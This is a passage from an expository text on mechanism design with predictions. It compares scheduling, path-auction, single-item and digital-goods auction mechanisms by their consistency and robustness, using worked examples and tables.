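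| Mechanism | Numbers in the advice | Consistency | Robustness | Robustness for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Lu, γ = 1 | nm | about 2 | n³ | 1,000,000 |
| AllocationScaledGreedy | m | 4 | about n²/3 | 3,300 |
| ScaledGreedy | nm | 6 | 2n | 200 |
| Cole and colleagues | 1 + n + m | 4 | 2.5n | 250 |
| EdgeSkip | nm | 4 | 2n − 2 | 198 |

The first two rows assume that the centre has an optimal schedule for the forecast, which can take extremely long to compute. The second and fourth rows still show that the extra 1 + n numbers help by reducing the robustness from order n² to order n.

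### The limits of weights

With unlimited computing time, EdgeSkip can start from an optimal reference schedule. Chan and colleagues prove that it is then C-consistent with a robustness of

max{n, (n−1)C/(C−1)}

for every C above 1, and that no weighted mechanism does better. They also prove a weaker lower bound of max{n, C/(C−1)} for all deterministic truthful mechanisms. For ten machines, the two formulas give:

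| Consistency C | Best robustness with weights | Lower bound for any deterministic truthful mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 189 | 21 |
| 1.1 | 99 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 27 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

A centre that accepts a worst-case ratio of 18 instead of 10 can guarantee a ratio of 2 when the forecast is correct. Lowering that ratio from 2 to 1.1 requires a much larger increase in the worst case. The table also shows that the fast version of EdgeSkip has a weaker guarantee than the frontier allows, with a robustness of 18 instead of 12 at consistency 4.

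To see where the 18 comes from, suppose the forecast describes nine machines that each have an hour of work, cut into many small jobs. A tenth machine has an hour-long job and could do any of the small jobs almost nine times as fast. The best schedule leaves the small jobs where they are and takes one hour. If the tenth machine did them all, it would need slightly more than two hours, so a mechanism with consistency 2 must leave some of them on the other nine machines. For each job it leaves, the weight on the tenth machine's report must be almost nine times the weight on the report of the machine that keeps the job. If the jobs are small enough, one machine, say machine 1, must keep at least nine of them.

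The true times may be completely different. Suppose all the other weights are equal, and each of the ten machines can do a different one of the ten jobs in an hour, so the best makespan is again one hour. Machine 1 could also do eight of the other machines' jobs in just under an hour each, and the tenth machine's job in just under nine hours. Machine 1 then has the lowest score for every job, so it gets all ten and works for almost 1 + 8 + 9 = 18 hours. If the other weights are unequal, some machine fares at least as badly, by an averaging argument.

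The lower bound for all deterministic truthful mechanisms uses only two machines and three jobs, and it also shows why perfect consistency rules out finite robustness. A dash marks a job that would take the machine an extremely long time.

| | Job a | Job b | Job c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1, forecast | 100 | 1 | – |
| Machine 2, forecast | – | 100 | 0.01 |
| Machine 1, true | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
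| Machine 2, true | – | 99.99 | 1 |

The best schedule for the forecast times gives job a to machine 1 and the other two jobs to machine 2, with a makespan of 100.01. Moving job b to machine 1 would raise the makespan to 101. The difference is less than 1%, but a mechanism with consistency 1 must choose the better schedule when the reports match the forecast.

If machine 1 now reports its true times, its reported time falls for job a and rises for job b, so by weak monotonicity it keeps job a and still doesn't get job b. Next, machine 2's report changes. The mechanism must leave job c on machine 2, because machine 1 would take enormously long to do it. Machine 2's reported time for job b falls slightly, so it cannot lose job b while keeping job c. It therefore works for 100.99 hours, although giving jobs a and b to machine 1 would have finished all the jobs in 1.02 hours. The ratio is about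 99, and replacing 100 with a million makes it about a million.

If the required consistency is only C, the number in place of 100 must stay below 1/(C−1), or the mechanism could choose the other schedule. The same argument then gives a bound of C/(C−1). For ten machines, this exceeds 10 only when C is below about 1.11, so for most values of C the bound does not improve on what was already known. With two machines, the two formulas are equal and the frontier is known. For three or more, nobody knows whether a truthful mechanism without fixed weights could do better than EdgeSkip.

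### Forecasts that are slightly wrong

In the earlier example, ScaledGreedy and EdgeSkip both send all ten jobs to the eleventh machine. The forecast shows no machine faster than the planned one, so all the weights are 1, and a machine needs only a tiny advantage to get all the jobs. AllocationScaledGreedy avoids this when β is well below n, because it handicaps every machine that is not recommended. Its ratio is at most (β+1)ρ̂, where ρ̂ is the quality of the recommendation, so it worsens only gradually as the advice gets worse.

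Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan give ScaledGreedy a safety margin by dividing the target machine's weight by the square of a tolerance η̄. If no predicted time is wrong by more than a factor of η̄, errors can shift the comparison between two machines by at most a factor of η̄², so every job stays on its target machine. In the example, a tolerance of 2 gives the planned machines a weight of ¼, and the last machine would have to be more than four times as fast as a planned machine to win its job.

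Chan and colleagues make the same change to EdgeSkip. The resulting mechanism, TolerantEdgeSkip, has a ratio of at most 4η² when the error η is within the tolerance η̄, and at most 1 + (2n−3)η̄² for any forecast. With ten machines, a tolerance of 2 raises the worst-case bound from 18 to 69. VCG guarantees a ratio of 10 without any forecast, and 4η² is already above 10 at an error of 1.6, so the 4η² bound is useful only for fairly accurate forecasts. With 100 machines, it is better than VCG's guarantee for errors below 5 that are within the tolerance.

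Chan and colleagues also ran the mechanisms on a standard scheduling benchmark, assuming honest reports. The benchmark has 12 tables of processing times for 512 jobs and 16 machines, from which they built smaller problems with 8 machines and 32 jobs. They made forecasts by multiplying the true times by random factors. In some tests the factors were independent, in others they depended mostly on the machine and the job, and in others they affected only 5% of the entries. They tested each type at seven error sizes, for 21 settings in total. EdgeSkip had a lower average ratio to the best makespan than ScaledGreedy in 17 settings, and TolerantEdgeSkip beat the tolerant version of ScaledGreedy in 16. The next table shows some of these averages.

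| Forecast | ScaledGreedy | EdgeSkip | TolerantEdgeSkip | Fixed schedule from the forecast | No forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.18 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 1.39 | 2.97 |
| Independent errors up to 2× | 2.90 | 2.89 | 2.13 | 1.76 | 2.97 |
| Independent errors up to 10× | 2.96 | 2.96 | 2.46 | 2.91 | 2.97 |
| Machine and job errors up to 10× | 2.88 | 2.87 | 3.86 | 2.35 | 2.97 |
| 5% of entries, errors up to 10× | 2.38 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.86 | 2.97 |

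EdgeSkip and ScaledGreedy perform similarly, and when independent errors reach a factor of 2, both do hardly better than VCG without a forecast. In all 21 settings, the centre would have done better than EdgeSkip by fixing the schedule from the forecast and ignoring the reports. A fixed schedule has no worst-case guarantee, but none of the tests included errors extreme enough to make such a guarantee necessary. TolerantEdgeSkip performed well under independent errors, even beyond its tolerance of 2, but had the worst result of all seven methods when large errors followed a pattern across machines and jobs. All the errors were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how these mechanisms would perform with forecasts from a real model, whose errors may be distributed quite differently.

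### Buying a path

Weights can also limit what a buyer pays. In a *path auction*, the buyer wants to pay as little as possible in total for a route between two points of a network. Each link belongs to an owner, and only the owner knows its cost. Xu and Lu compare the buyer's payment with the cost of the second-cheapest path.

Suppose two separate paths have ten links each. Each link costs 1 on the first path and 2 on the second, so the paths cost 10 and 20. VCG buys the cheaper path and pays each link's owner a threshold payment of 11, the most that owner could have asked for without pushing the path's total above 20. These payments add up to 110, which is 5.5 times the benchmark of 20. With n owners, this ratio can be of order n, and no truthful mechanism without predictions can guarantee a ratio of smaller order.

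Xu and Lu's mechanism finds the path with the lowest predicted cost and sets a limit for each link on it of γ times the link's predicted cost. If every owner on that path asks for less than the limit, the path's total gets a weight of γ/n. If any owner asks for more, the weight is n/γ. Other paths have a weight of 1, and the path with the lowest weighted total wins.

In the example with γ = 2 and a correct forecast, the cheaper path has a weight of 0.1 and easily wins. An owner who asked for more than 2 would raise the weight to 10 and lose, so each owner receives 2. The buyer pays 20 in total, compared with 110 under VCG.

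Here the weight depends on the bids, so the mechanism does test the forecast against the reports. Raising a bid never lowers the path's weight, so the allocation is monotone and the mechanism is still truthful.

When a path's owner exceeds the limit, the mechanism gives the path a large weight, which keeps it in the auction as a weak competitor. The mechanism can't simply exclude the path, as a seller can exclude a bidder. If three paths cost 1, 1 and a million, excluding one of the cheap ones would let the owner of the other charge up to a million.

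The mechanism's consistency is 2γ and its robustness is n²/γ, for γ between 1 and the cube root of n. If the error η is at most γ, the ratio is at most γ(1+η). If the error is larger, the buyer can pay far more than under VCG. Suppose one link on the cheaper path costs 3 instead of the predicted 1. Its owner's honest bid exceeds the limit, which raises the path's weighted total to 120, and the other path wins. Each owner on that path could have bid up to 102, so the buyer pays 1,020. VCG would still have bought the cheaper path and paid 92.

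Xu and Lu prove that, even for errors within the tolerance, every deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio of order η² or worse, as long as η is at most of order √n. They use two separate paths with n/2 links each and a predicted cost of 1 for every link. For each pair of links, one from each path, they consider the case where those two links cost η and all others cost 1/η. The mechanism must choose one path in each case, so the link on the other path loses. Counting over all such pairs shows that some link loses to at least n/4 links on the other path.

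Now suppose that only that link costs η. The other path still wins, and each of those n/4 owners could have asked for η. The buyer therefore pays at least nη/4. The losing path costs about n/(2η) when η is small compared with √n, so the ratio is about η²/2. Xu and Lu's bound of γ(1+η) is also of order η² when the error is just below the tolerance, so no deterministic truthful mechanism could improve on it at that error by more than a constant factor.

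## Selling one item: advice as a price floor

A good forecast keeps the buyer in a path auction from paying too much, whereas a seller of one item worries about earning too little. If three bidders value the item at 1,000, 1 and 1, a second-price auction gives it to the bidder who values it most but earns only 1. Sellers usually guard against this with a *reserve price*, a price floor below which they refuse to sell. A good floor is hard to choose because the revenue from a lone serious bidder rises with the floor up to her value, then falls to zero.

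In *Revenue Optimization with Approximate Bid Predictions* (2017), Muñoz Medina and Vassilvitskii grouped past auctions by their predicted bids and computed the best price floor for each group. They bounded the gap between the average bid and the average revenue in terms of the predictor's average error. That bound covers many auctions taken together, whereas later researchers sought a guarantee for each auction, with values between 1 and h and the highest value as the benchmark. Without advice, as shown earlier, no deterministic truthful auction has a ratio better than h.

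### Separate floors for separate bidders

Xu and Lu start from a forecast of every bidder's value. Call the bidder with the highest forecast the favourite, and let v̂₁ be her forecast. The seller picks an error tolerance γ of at least 1 and then does the following, raising any floor below 1 to 1:

1. Give the favourite a floor of v̂₁/γ.
2. Give a floor of v̂₁/γ² to every other bidder whose forecast is at least that high, unless this would cover all the other bidders.
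3. Give everyone else a floor of 1, the lowest permitted bid.
4. Drop the bidders who bid less than their floors, and sell to the highest remaining bidder. She pays her own floor or the highest remaining rival bid, whichever is larger.

A higher bid can only help a bidder win, so the auction is truthful. Suppose h is 1,000, the forecasts are 1,000, 1 and 1, and γ is 2. The favourite's floor is then 500. Suppose also that the other two bidders each bid 1. If the favourite's value is 500, she wins and pays 500. If her value is 499, she drops out, and one of the others gets the item for 1.

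While the error η is within the tolerance, the ratio is at most γη, so it never exceeds 4 in this example. It reaches 4 only when the forecast is too low. If the forecast is 500 and the true value is 1,000, the floor is 250 and the seller earns a quarter of the value. When the forecast is too high, the ratio improves as the favourite's value falls towards her floor. With a floor of 500, the ratio is 2 at a value of 1,000 and 1 at a value of 500. Below 500, the revenue disappears.

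The second floor reduces the loss in some of these failures. If the forecasts are 1,000, 400 and 1, the second bidder gets a floor of 250. When the true values are 499, 400 and 1, the favourite drops out and the second bidder pays 250 instead of 1. The seller can't give every bidder such a floor, because the item might then go unsold. With forecasts of 1,000, 400 and 300, only the favourite has a high floor. If she drops out, the other two still compete, and the seller earns 300 if both their forecasts are accurate.

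With only two bidders and similar forecasts, dropping the favourite would leave the other bidder without a rival. Xu and Lu's mechanism therefore keeps the favourite in the auction even when she bids below her floor, but divides her bid by γ². If the forecasts are 1,000 and 400 and the bids are 499 and 400, the favourite's bid counts as about 125, so the other bidder wins and pays that amount.

Once η exceeds the tolerance γ, Xu and Lu's bound on the ratio is the larger of γ²η² and hη/γ², capped at h. For h = 1,000 and γ = 2, the bound jumps from 4 to about 500 as η passes 2.

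### Why the drop is unavoidable

No deterministic auction can remove this jump. The earlier argument for a consistency of 1.25 works for any consistency γ. If the forecasts are h and 1, the first bidder must lose at every value below h/γ, or she would pay too little when the forecast is right. When her value is h/η, with η just above γ, she therefore loses, and her rival, whose value is 1, pays at most 1, so the ratio is at least h/η.

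For h = 1,000 and γ = 2, this lower bound is almost 500, so the drop in Xu and Lu's auction is about as small as it can be. Their upper bound matches the lower bound in this way for γ up to the fifth root of h, about 4 here. A larger tolerance delays the drop and shrinks it somewhat, but a seller who chooses γ = 4 may collect only 250 even when a forecast of 1,000 is correct.

Even when the forecast error is within the tolerance, a floor above v̂₁/γ earns more if the forecast is too low but can exclude the favourite if it is too high. Suppose the forecast is 500, the tolerance is 2 and the other bidder is worth 1. Xu and Lu's floor is 250. If the favourite is worth 750, raising the floor to 400 reduces the ratio from 3 to about 1.9. But if the error is the same size in the other direction, she is worth 333, which is below the raised floor, and the seller earns 1. Xu and Lu prove a general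 result for errors whose size is drawn uniformly between 1 and γ and whose direction is the worst possible. Every deterministic truthful auction with consistency γ has an average ratio of at least γ(γ+1)/2, and theirs achieves this bound. The result requires γ to be below the fourth root of 2h/3, which is about 5 when h is 1,000.

### Drawing the floor at random

Randomization helps a great deal even without a forecast. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, describes a seller who faces one buyer and draws a price at random. The price is 1 with probability ρ, and higher prices p have density ρ/p. A buyer with value v accepts every price up to v, so the seller earns on average

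ρ·1 + ∫₁ᵛ p·(ρ/p) dp = ρv.

The seller earns a share ρ of the value on average, whatever the value is. The probabilities must add up to 1, so ρ = 1/(1 + ln h). For h = 1,000, the seller can guarantee about 13% of the value, compared with 0.1% for a deterministic auction. No random price can guarantee more, because Hartline constructs a distribution of values for which every price earns this same share on average.

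Caragiannis and Kalantzis (2024), in *Randomized learning-augmented auctions with revenue guarantees*, add a forecast û of the highest value. *Online Mechanism Design with Predictions* (2023) uses the same kind of advice for bidders who arrive over time. Caragiannis and Kalantzis consider auctions that treat all bidders alike and sell only to a highest bidder. They state guarantees as fractions of the highest value, so γ now stands for the consistency itself, and γ = ½ corresponds to a tolerance of 2 in Xu and Lu's auction. A truthful auction in this class with consistency γ and robustness ρ, where ρ is at most γ, exists exactly when

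γ + ρ ln max{û, hρ/γ} ≤ 1.

The logarithm comes from the payments. Let x(t) be the probability that a bidder with value t wins, and p(t) her average payment. If x rises slightly near t, truthfulness requires p to rise by t times as much. If the extra chance cost less, bidders with slightly lower values would overbid to get it, and if it cost more, bidders with slightly higher values would underbid to avoid it. To keep earning a share ρ of the bidder's value as values rise, the seller needs p to grow by ρ per unit of value, so x must grow by ρ/t per unit. Between values of 1 and t, this uses up ρ ln t of the available probability.

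With a single bidder, we can read the condition as a budget for the random price:

- The price 1 needs probability ρ.
- Prices between 1 and û need ρ ln û in total.
- The price û itself needs γ − ρ, which lifts the seller's share from ρ to γ when the forecast is right.
- Prices between û and γû/ρ need nothing, because an average revenue of γû is still at least a share ρ of those values.
- If h is larger than γû/ρ, the prices above that point need ρ ln(hρ/(γû)).

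The total is γ + ρ ln û or γ + ρ ln(hρ/γ), whichever is larger, and it can't exceed 1.

Suppose h = 100 and γ = ½. Caragiannis and Kalantzis mention a robustness of 1/(2(1 + ln 100)), about 0.089, which is possible for every forecast. Their exact condition allows higher robustness, up to about 0.109 when the forecast is 100 and about 0.148 for any forecast below 29. The optimal auction treats a single bidder as follows when the forecast is 10.

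| Bidder's value | Chance that she wins | Average revenue | Share of her value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.15 | 15% |
| 9 | 47% | 1.33 | 15% |
| 10 | 84% | 5.00 | 50% |
| 20 | 84% | 5.00 | 25% |
| 34 | 84% | 5.02 | 15% |
| 100 | 100% | 14.8 | 15% |

Suppose instead that the seller tosses a biased coin, posting the forecast as the price with probability 0.39 and otherwise drawing Hartline's random price. Consistency is also ½, and robustness is 0.109 for any forecast, so the coin toss is optimal for a forecast of 100. For lower forecasts, the seller can do better than the coin toss. Posting the forecast already earns revenue when the buyer's value is above it, so the seller can shift probability from high prices to low ones.

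The auction that Caragiannis and Kalantzis build in their proof gives up revenue when there are several serious bidders. If the forecast is 10 and the bids are 90 and 80, it earns 13 on average, because it is designed to earn only the guaranteed share. The seller can do better by drawing a price floor from the single-bidder price distribution before seeing the bids, then running a second-price auction with that floor. This auction is universally truthful, and it keeps both guarantees because competition can only raise the price. With the same forecast and bids, it earns about 79 on average.

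### From a sudden drop to a gradual one

The random floor still responds sharply to small errors. In the table above, a bidder worth 9 brings in 1.33 and a bidder worth 10 brings in 5, because a large part of the probability sits on the forecast itself. Caragiannis and Kalantzis therefore also let the seller choose a whole function ρ(η), the share to earn when the highest value differs from the forecast by a factor of η. If ρ(η) never increases and ηρ(η) never decreases, a truthful auction in their class can achieve it exactly when

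ρ(h/û) + ∫₁^û ρ(z)/z dz + ∫₁^(h/û) ρ(z)/z dz ≤ 1.

The two integrals count the probability needed for values below and above the forecast. From this condition they derive three families of guarantees that hold for every forecast:

- 1 / [(1 + π/ε)(1 + (ln η)^(1+ε))], for ε between 0 and 1, which needs no upper limit on values
- 1 / [(1 + 2 ln(1 + ln h))(1 + ln η)]
- (1 − ε) / [2(1 + ln h)^(1−ε)(1 + ln η)^ε], for ε between 0 and 1

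All three guarantees decline slowly as the forecast error grows, but they start low. With ε = 1, the first is 24% of the highest value when the forecast is exact. For h = 1,000, it exceeds the 13% available without a forecast only while the error is below a factor of about 2.6. The second starts at 19% and loses its advantage at a factor of about 1.7. The third is below 13% at every error, whatever ε the seller chooses, so it is useful only when the range of values is far wider.

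These constants have to work for every forecast, so the exact condition gives better ones for a particular forecast. For example, if h and the forecast are both 1,000, the seller can achieve ρ(η) = 0.412/(1 + (ln η)²). The next table compares average revenues when the favourite's value is at or below this forecast and the other bids are 1.

| Favourite's value | Fixed floor of 500 | Random floor, consistency ½ | Random floor with gradual decline | Random price, no forecast |
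|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 412 | 126 |
| 999 | 500 | 72 | 412 | 126 |
| 900 | 500 | 65 | 367 | 114 |
| 500 | 500 | 36 | 139 | 63 |
| 499 | 1 | 36 | 139 | 63 |
| 100 | 1 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The random floor that is optimal for consistency and robustness does worse than using no forecast unless the forecast is exactly right. Spreading its probability over nearby prices lowers revenue by 88 when the forecast is exact but earns several times as much when it is slightly wrong. A seller who is confident that the forecast is never more than twice the true value should still use the fixed floor, which earns 500 throughout that range. Randomizing is worthwhile for sellers who cannot rule out larger overestimates.

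### When the seller knows how values are distributed

All these guarantees assume that the seller knows only the range of values. If the seller also knows the distribution of values, a wrong forecast is less damaging, because the seller can fall back on the best price for that distribution, called the *monopoly price*. Tang and colleagues study this setting with the hidden signal described earlier, which is either accurate or an unrelated draw.

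For some distributions, a hidden price then loses nothing in either case. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The seller puts the signal in a sealed envelope as the price, and the buyer must decide whether to buy before opening it. If she knows the signal is accurate, she knows the price equals her value and is willing to buy. If she knows it is an unrelated draw, she expects to pay 50 and buys only if her value is at least 50. Since 50 is also the monopoly price, the seller earns as much as the best posted price would. The scheme depends on buyers who accept when they expect no gain, and who can't back out if the price turns out to exceed their value.

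With an extra guessing step, Tang and colleagues extend this result to every distribution whose average value is at most its monopoly price, including the exponential distribution. For other distributions, the seller can use the discount for guessing the signal, described earlier. The default price is then the most profitable price at or above the signal. When a random signal falls below the monopoly price, the seller charges the monopoly price and loses nothing. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki, 2025) assumes that the seller also knows how often the signal is wrong.

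### A buyer known only through a forecast

Sometimes a potential buyer doesn't bid, perhaps to protect her privacy or because she is unsure what to bid. Caragiannis and Kalantzis (2025), in *Mechanisms for Selling an Item*, call her a *profiled agent*. She competes with one ordinary bidder, and both draw their values from the same known distribution F with density f. The seller sees the bid and a forecast v̂ of the profiled agent's value, then either sells to the bidder or makes the profiled agent a single offer, which she accepts if it is no higher than her value.

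If she refuses, the item stays unsold. The seller can't return to the bidder, who could otherwise bid low, hoping to get the item cheaply after a refusal.

The benchmark is the highest average revenue possible when the forecast is always right. To reach it, the seller compares the forecast with the bidder's *virtual value*,

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

Myerson showed that a truthful auction's average revenue from a bidder equals the average of her virtual value φ, counted as zero when she loses. With an accurate forecast v̂, the seller can get the profiled agent's full value by offering her the item at that price. To maximize revenue, the seller therefore sells to the bidder if φ of her bid is at least v̂, and charges her the bid at which the two are equal. Otherwise the seller offers the item to the profiled agent at v̂.

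If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, φ(v) is 2v − 100. With a forecast of 60, the bidder wins if she bids at least 80, and she pays 80. If she bids less, the mechanism offers the item to the profiled agent for 60. When forecasts are always right, this mechanism earns 58.3 on average, of which 41.7 comes from the profiled agent.

In the worst case, almost every forecast is a little too high. The profiled agent then refuses nearly every offer, and the seller earns only the 16.7 from the bidder, or 29% of the benchmark. The guarantee of about 9% mentioned earlier is 1/(4e). Caragiannis and Kalantzis prove it for every distribution with a *monotone hazard rate*, meaning that f(v)/(1 − F(v)) never falls as v rises. The uniform, normal and exponential distributions all have this property.

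The proof compares the bidder's floor with the forecast. If the seller used the forecast as the floor, the average revenue from the bidder would be at least a quarter of the average value, by an earlier theorem. The mechanism's floor is higher than the forecast, but under the hazard-rate condition the higher floor reduces the chance of a sale by a factor of at most e. The average revenue from the bidder is therefore at least 1/(4e) of the average value, and a slightly more careful calculation gives the same fraction of the benchmark.

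A seller who distrusts the forecast can ignore it. Caragiannis and Kalantzis set the bidder a fixed floor and, if she bids below it, offer the profiled agent the monopoly price. This mechanism has the 37% guarantee mentioned earlier (exactly 1/e), which holds for the same distributions. For values between 0 and 100, both prices are 50 and the seller earns 37.5 on average, or 64% of the benchmark, however bad the forecast is. They describe coin tosses between the two mechanisms as a frontier, but they don't prove that no other mechanism does better.

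Both guarantees need the hazard-rate condition. Suppose the chance that a value exceeds z is 1/(z+1)^1.1, so that a few buyers have enormous values. A seller who knew each buyer's value could earn 10 per buyer on average, while the best posted price earns about 0.72. As the exponent approaches 1, the informed seller's revenue grows without limit, while revenue from the best posted price stays below 1. When the forecast is wrong, both mechanisms then earn a share of the benchmark that shrinks toward zero.

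## Selling unlimited copies: advice as a single price

A seller of software licences or e-books can make another copy for almost nothing, so selling to one buyer never means turning another away. If each buyer wants one copy, the seller doesn't need to find the person with the highest value. Choosing the price is difficult because a higher price earns more from each sale but loses buyers.

By the taxation principle, a buyer's price in a truthful auction cannot depend on her own bid. With unlimited copies, the converse also holds, so the seller can use any rule to compute each buyer's price from the other bids, and the auction will be truthful.

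### Two benchmarks

Suppose four buyers value a copy at 10, 4, 4 and 1, and the seller charges everyone the same price.

| Price | Copies sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

The best revenue from a single price, F, is 12. A second benchmark, F₂, is the best revenue from a single price at which at least two buyers buy, and it is also 12. If the first buyer's value rises to 1,000, F becomes 1,000 but F₂ stays at 12.

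In *Competitive Auctions*, Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues introduced F₂ because no truthful auction without advice can guarantee a fixed fraction of F. In such an auction, the other three bids determine how likely the first buyer is to face each price. For some large enough h, her price exceeds h at most 1% of the time. If her value is 100h, the seller expects at most h from prices up to h and at most h from higher prices, or at most 2% of her value. The same argument works for any percentage.

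A seller can, however, guarantee a fraction of F₂. Chen, Gravin and Lu (*Optimal Competitive Auctions*, 2014) proved that the best possible ratio of F₂ to guaranteed revenue, called λ here, is 2 for two buyers and 13/6 for three, and rises to about 2.42 as the number of buyers grows. With two buyers, the seller can achieve this ratio by offering each buyer the other's bid as a price. For larger markets, they proved that an optimal auction exists but didn't give a simple rule for it.

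A seller could split the buyers into two groups at random, find the best price for each group, and charge it to the other group. If the buyers in one group have values 10 and 4, and those in the other have 4 and 1, the best prices are 10 and 4. The first two buyers pay 4 each, the others refuse to pay 10, and the seller earns 8. *On Random Sampling Auctions for Digital Goods* (Alaei, Malekian and Srinivasan, 2013) proves that this auction's ratio is at most 4.68. Goldberg and colleagues achieve a ratio of 4 by using each group's best revenue, instead of its best price, as a target for the other group.

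### A forecast for every buyer

In *Competitive Auctions with Imperfect Predictions*, Lu, Wan and Zhang give the seller a forecast of each buyer's value. When the forecasts are exact, their auction charges every buyer her full value and earns 19 in the example, more than any single price would. Its consistency is therefore perfect even when measured against the sum of all values.

A rule that charged each buyer her forecast only when all bids matched the forecasts would be untruthful, like the earlier switching rule. Lu, Wan and Zhang therefore check only the other buyers' bids when setting a buyer's price. If those bids all match their forecasts, she is offered her own forecast as the price. Otherwise, her price is the one an auction without advice would set for her. Goldberg and colleagues had already used this method, though not for forecasts, to build "hard-coded" auctions that collect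 every buyer's full value for one particular list of bids.

The test causes problems when exactly one forecast is wrong, because different buyers then face different auctions. Suppose the forecasts for two buyers are 10 and 4, and the true values are 9 and 4. The second buyer's bid matches her forecast, so the seller offers the first buyer a price of 10, which she refuses. The first buyer's bid doesn't match her forecast, so the seller offers the second buyer a price equal to the first buyer's bid of 9, which she also refuses. The seller earns nothing, although F₂ is 8.

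Lu, Wan and Zhang therefore add a coin toss. With probability 2/(λ+2), the seller charges every buyer her forecast, and otherwise the seller applies the test. If only one forecast is wrong, charging the forecasts still collects the full values of all the other buyers, which add up to at least half of F₂. If two or more forecasts are wrong, every buyer has a rival whose forecast is wrong, so applying the test means running the auction without advice for everyone, which earns at least F₂/λ. In both cases, the seller's expected revenue is at least F₂/(λ+2), so the robustness ratio is at most 4.42. When all the forecasts are right, both branches charge every buyer her full value, so the coin toss does not reduce revenue.

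This perfect consistency disappears at the slightest error. If all four forecasts in the example are 1% too high, every buyer refuses her forecast price, so every test fails and the guarantee drops from 19 to about 2.8.

In the error-tolerant version, the test counts a rival's forecast as wrong only if it differs from her bid by more than a factor of γ, the tolerance, and the seller draws a random price around each forecast instead of charging the forecast. With γ = 2, each buyer's price can be either her forecast or half of it, with equal probability. A buyer whose value is just below her forecast then buys half the time, at half the forecast, so she pays about a quarter of her value on average. The seller earns at least a quarter of the sum of all values as long as no forecast is off by more than a factor of 2. In the example, the seller now earns 14.25 instead of 19 when the forecasts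 are exact, and about 4.8 when they are 1% too high. If an error exceeds the tolerance, the guarantee falls to about a tenth of F₂.

### A forecast of the best price

Prasad and colleagues give the seller much less information, only a single price p̂. This advice is correct if charging everyone p̂ earns F. Sellers can estimate such a price from past markets, even when the buyers are new or anonymous.

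The mechanism is the coin toss described earlier, which posts p̂ to everyone with probability α and otherwise runs the best auction without advice. Its consistency is α, as a fraction of F, and its robustness is (1−α)/λ, as a fraction of F₂. For α = 0.5, the seller can count on half of F if the forecast is right. If it is wrong, she can count on a quarter of F₂ with two buyers and about 21% with many. If her fallback is the simpler auction with a ratio of 4, she can count on 12.5% of F₂ when the forecast is wrong.

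The next table uses α = 0.5 and the buyers with values 10, 4, 4 and 1. With four buyers, λ is about 2.24, so the fallback contributes at least 2.7 to the average whatever the forecast is.

| Forecast price | Revenue if posted | Average revenue of the mechanism (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 4 (correct) | 12 | 8.7 |
| 4.10 | 4.10 | 4.7 |
| 11 | 0 | 2.7 |

### The pricing budget

Prasad and colleagues prove that every universally truthful auction with a price forecast satisfies

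c + λr ≤ 1,

where c is the consistency and r the robustness. The coin toss gives equality for every α, so it is optimal even among auctions that adjust the forecast or combine it with the bids in some complicated way.

The proof uses random buyers for whom every price of at least 1 earns the same average revenue. Suppose a buyer's value exceeds z with probability 1/z, for every z of at least 1. A price of 2 sells half the time and a price of 100 sells 1% of the time, so both earn 1 on average. Choosing the price at random cannot raise that average, so the seller can only choose which buyer values the revenue comes from.

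Now take two buyers and a very high forecast H, say a million. Prasad and colleagues change the distribution slightly. Values between 1 and H/2 stay as likely as before, a value of exactly H has probability 1/H, and with the small remaining probability a buyer wants nothing. No price earns more than 1 per buyer, so the total is at most 2. Two cases use up this budget:

- **Both values are at most H/2.** The forecast is wrong, so the auction must earn at least r times F₂, which is twice the lower value. The lower value exceeds z with probability 1/z², so it averages about 2 and F₂ averages about 4. This case needs 4r.
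- **One value is H and the other is at most H/2.** The forecast is right, so the auction must earn at least cH. This happens with probability of about 2/H, so it needs 2c.

As H grows, the approximations become exact and give 4r + 2c ≤ 2, or c + 2r ≤ 1. A price of H earns money only in the second case, while a price of 3 earns almost all its money in the first, so a seller cannot use the same part of the budget for both. With n buyers, the budget is n, F₂ averages nλ, and the same steps give c + λr ≤ 1. Prasad and colleagues report that ChatGPT 5.6 helped them extend the proof from two buyers to n.

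Caragiannis and Kalantzis used the same weights for the sale of one item. Their condition includes the upper limit h because their benchmark was the highest value, whose average under these weights grows with the logarithm of h. F₂ has a finite average even without an upper limit, so h does not appear in c + λr ≤ 1.

Prasad and colleagues leave open whether mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation could do better. Such mechanisms cannot do better in this market, as long as honest buyers never expect a loss. With the other bids fixed, the seller can replace the mechanism's sale to any one buyer with a random price, as in the earlier example with a single bidder. The buyer's chances of winning stay the same and, by Myerson's theorem, the seller earns at least as much on average. Since copies are unlimited, the seller can do this for each buyer separately, and the resulting auction is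 universally truthful.

Lu, Wan and Zhang use a similar calculation to prove that, in auctions with a forecast for every buyer, perfect consistency requires a robustness ratio R of at least 3. Suppose the forecasts for two buyers are 1 and H. To collect the full value when both forecasts are right, the seller must charge the second buyer H whenever the first bids 1. If the second buyer's value is actually between 1 and H, only the first buyer can pay. F₂ is then 2, so her price must be at most 1 with a probability of at least 2/R. Her price can't depend on her own bid, so she gets the same low price just as often when her value is enormous. This uses 2/R of the total budget of 2 and earns almost nothing when both values are large. The remaining 2 − 2/R must cover the 4/R that robustness requires, so R is at least 3. The best ratio is between 3 and 4.42, but nobody knows its exact value.

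### Overestimates and random discounts

In the table for α = 0.5, a forecast of 3 costs the seller much less than a forecast of 4.10, although 3 is further from the best price. If the forecast is too low by a factor of η, everyone who would have paid the best price still buys, so posting the forecast as the price earns at least F/η. If the forecast is even slightly too high, posting it may lose every sale.

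To protect against overestimates, the seller can post a random discount on the forecast, but this uses the same budget. Let ρ(s) be the fraction of F that an auction guarantees when the forecast is eˢ times the best price. Prasad and colleagues prove that

c + λr + ∫₀^∞ ρ(s) ds ≤ 1.

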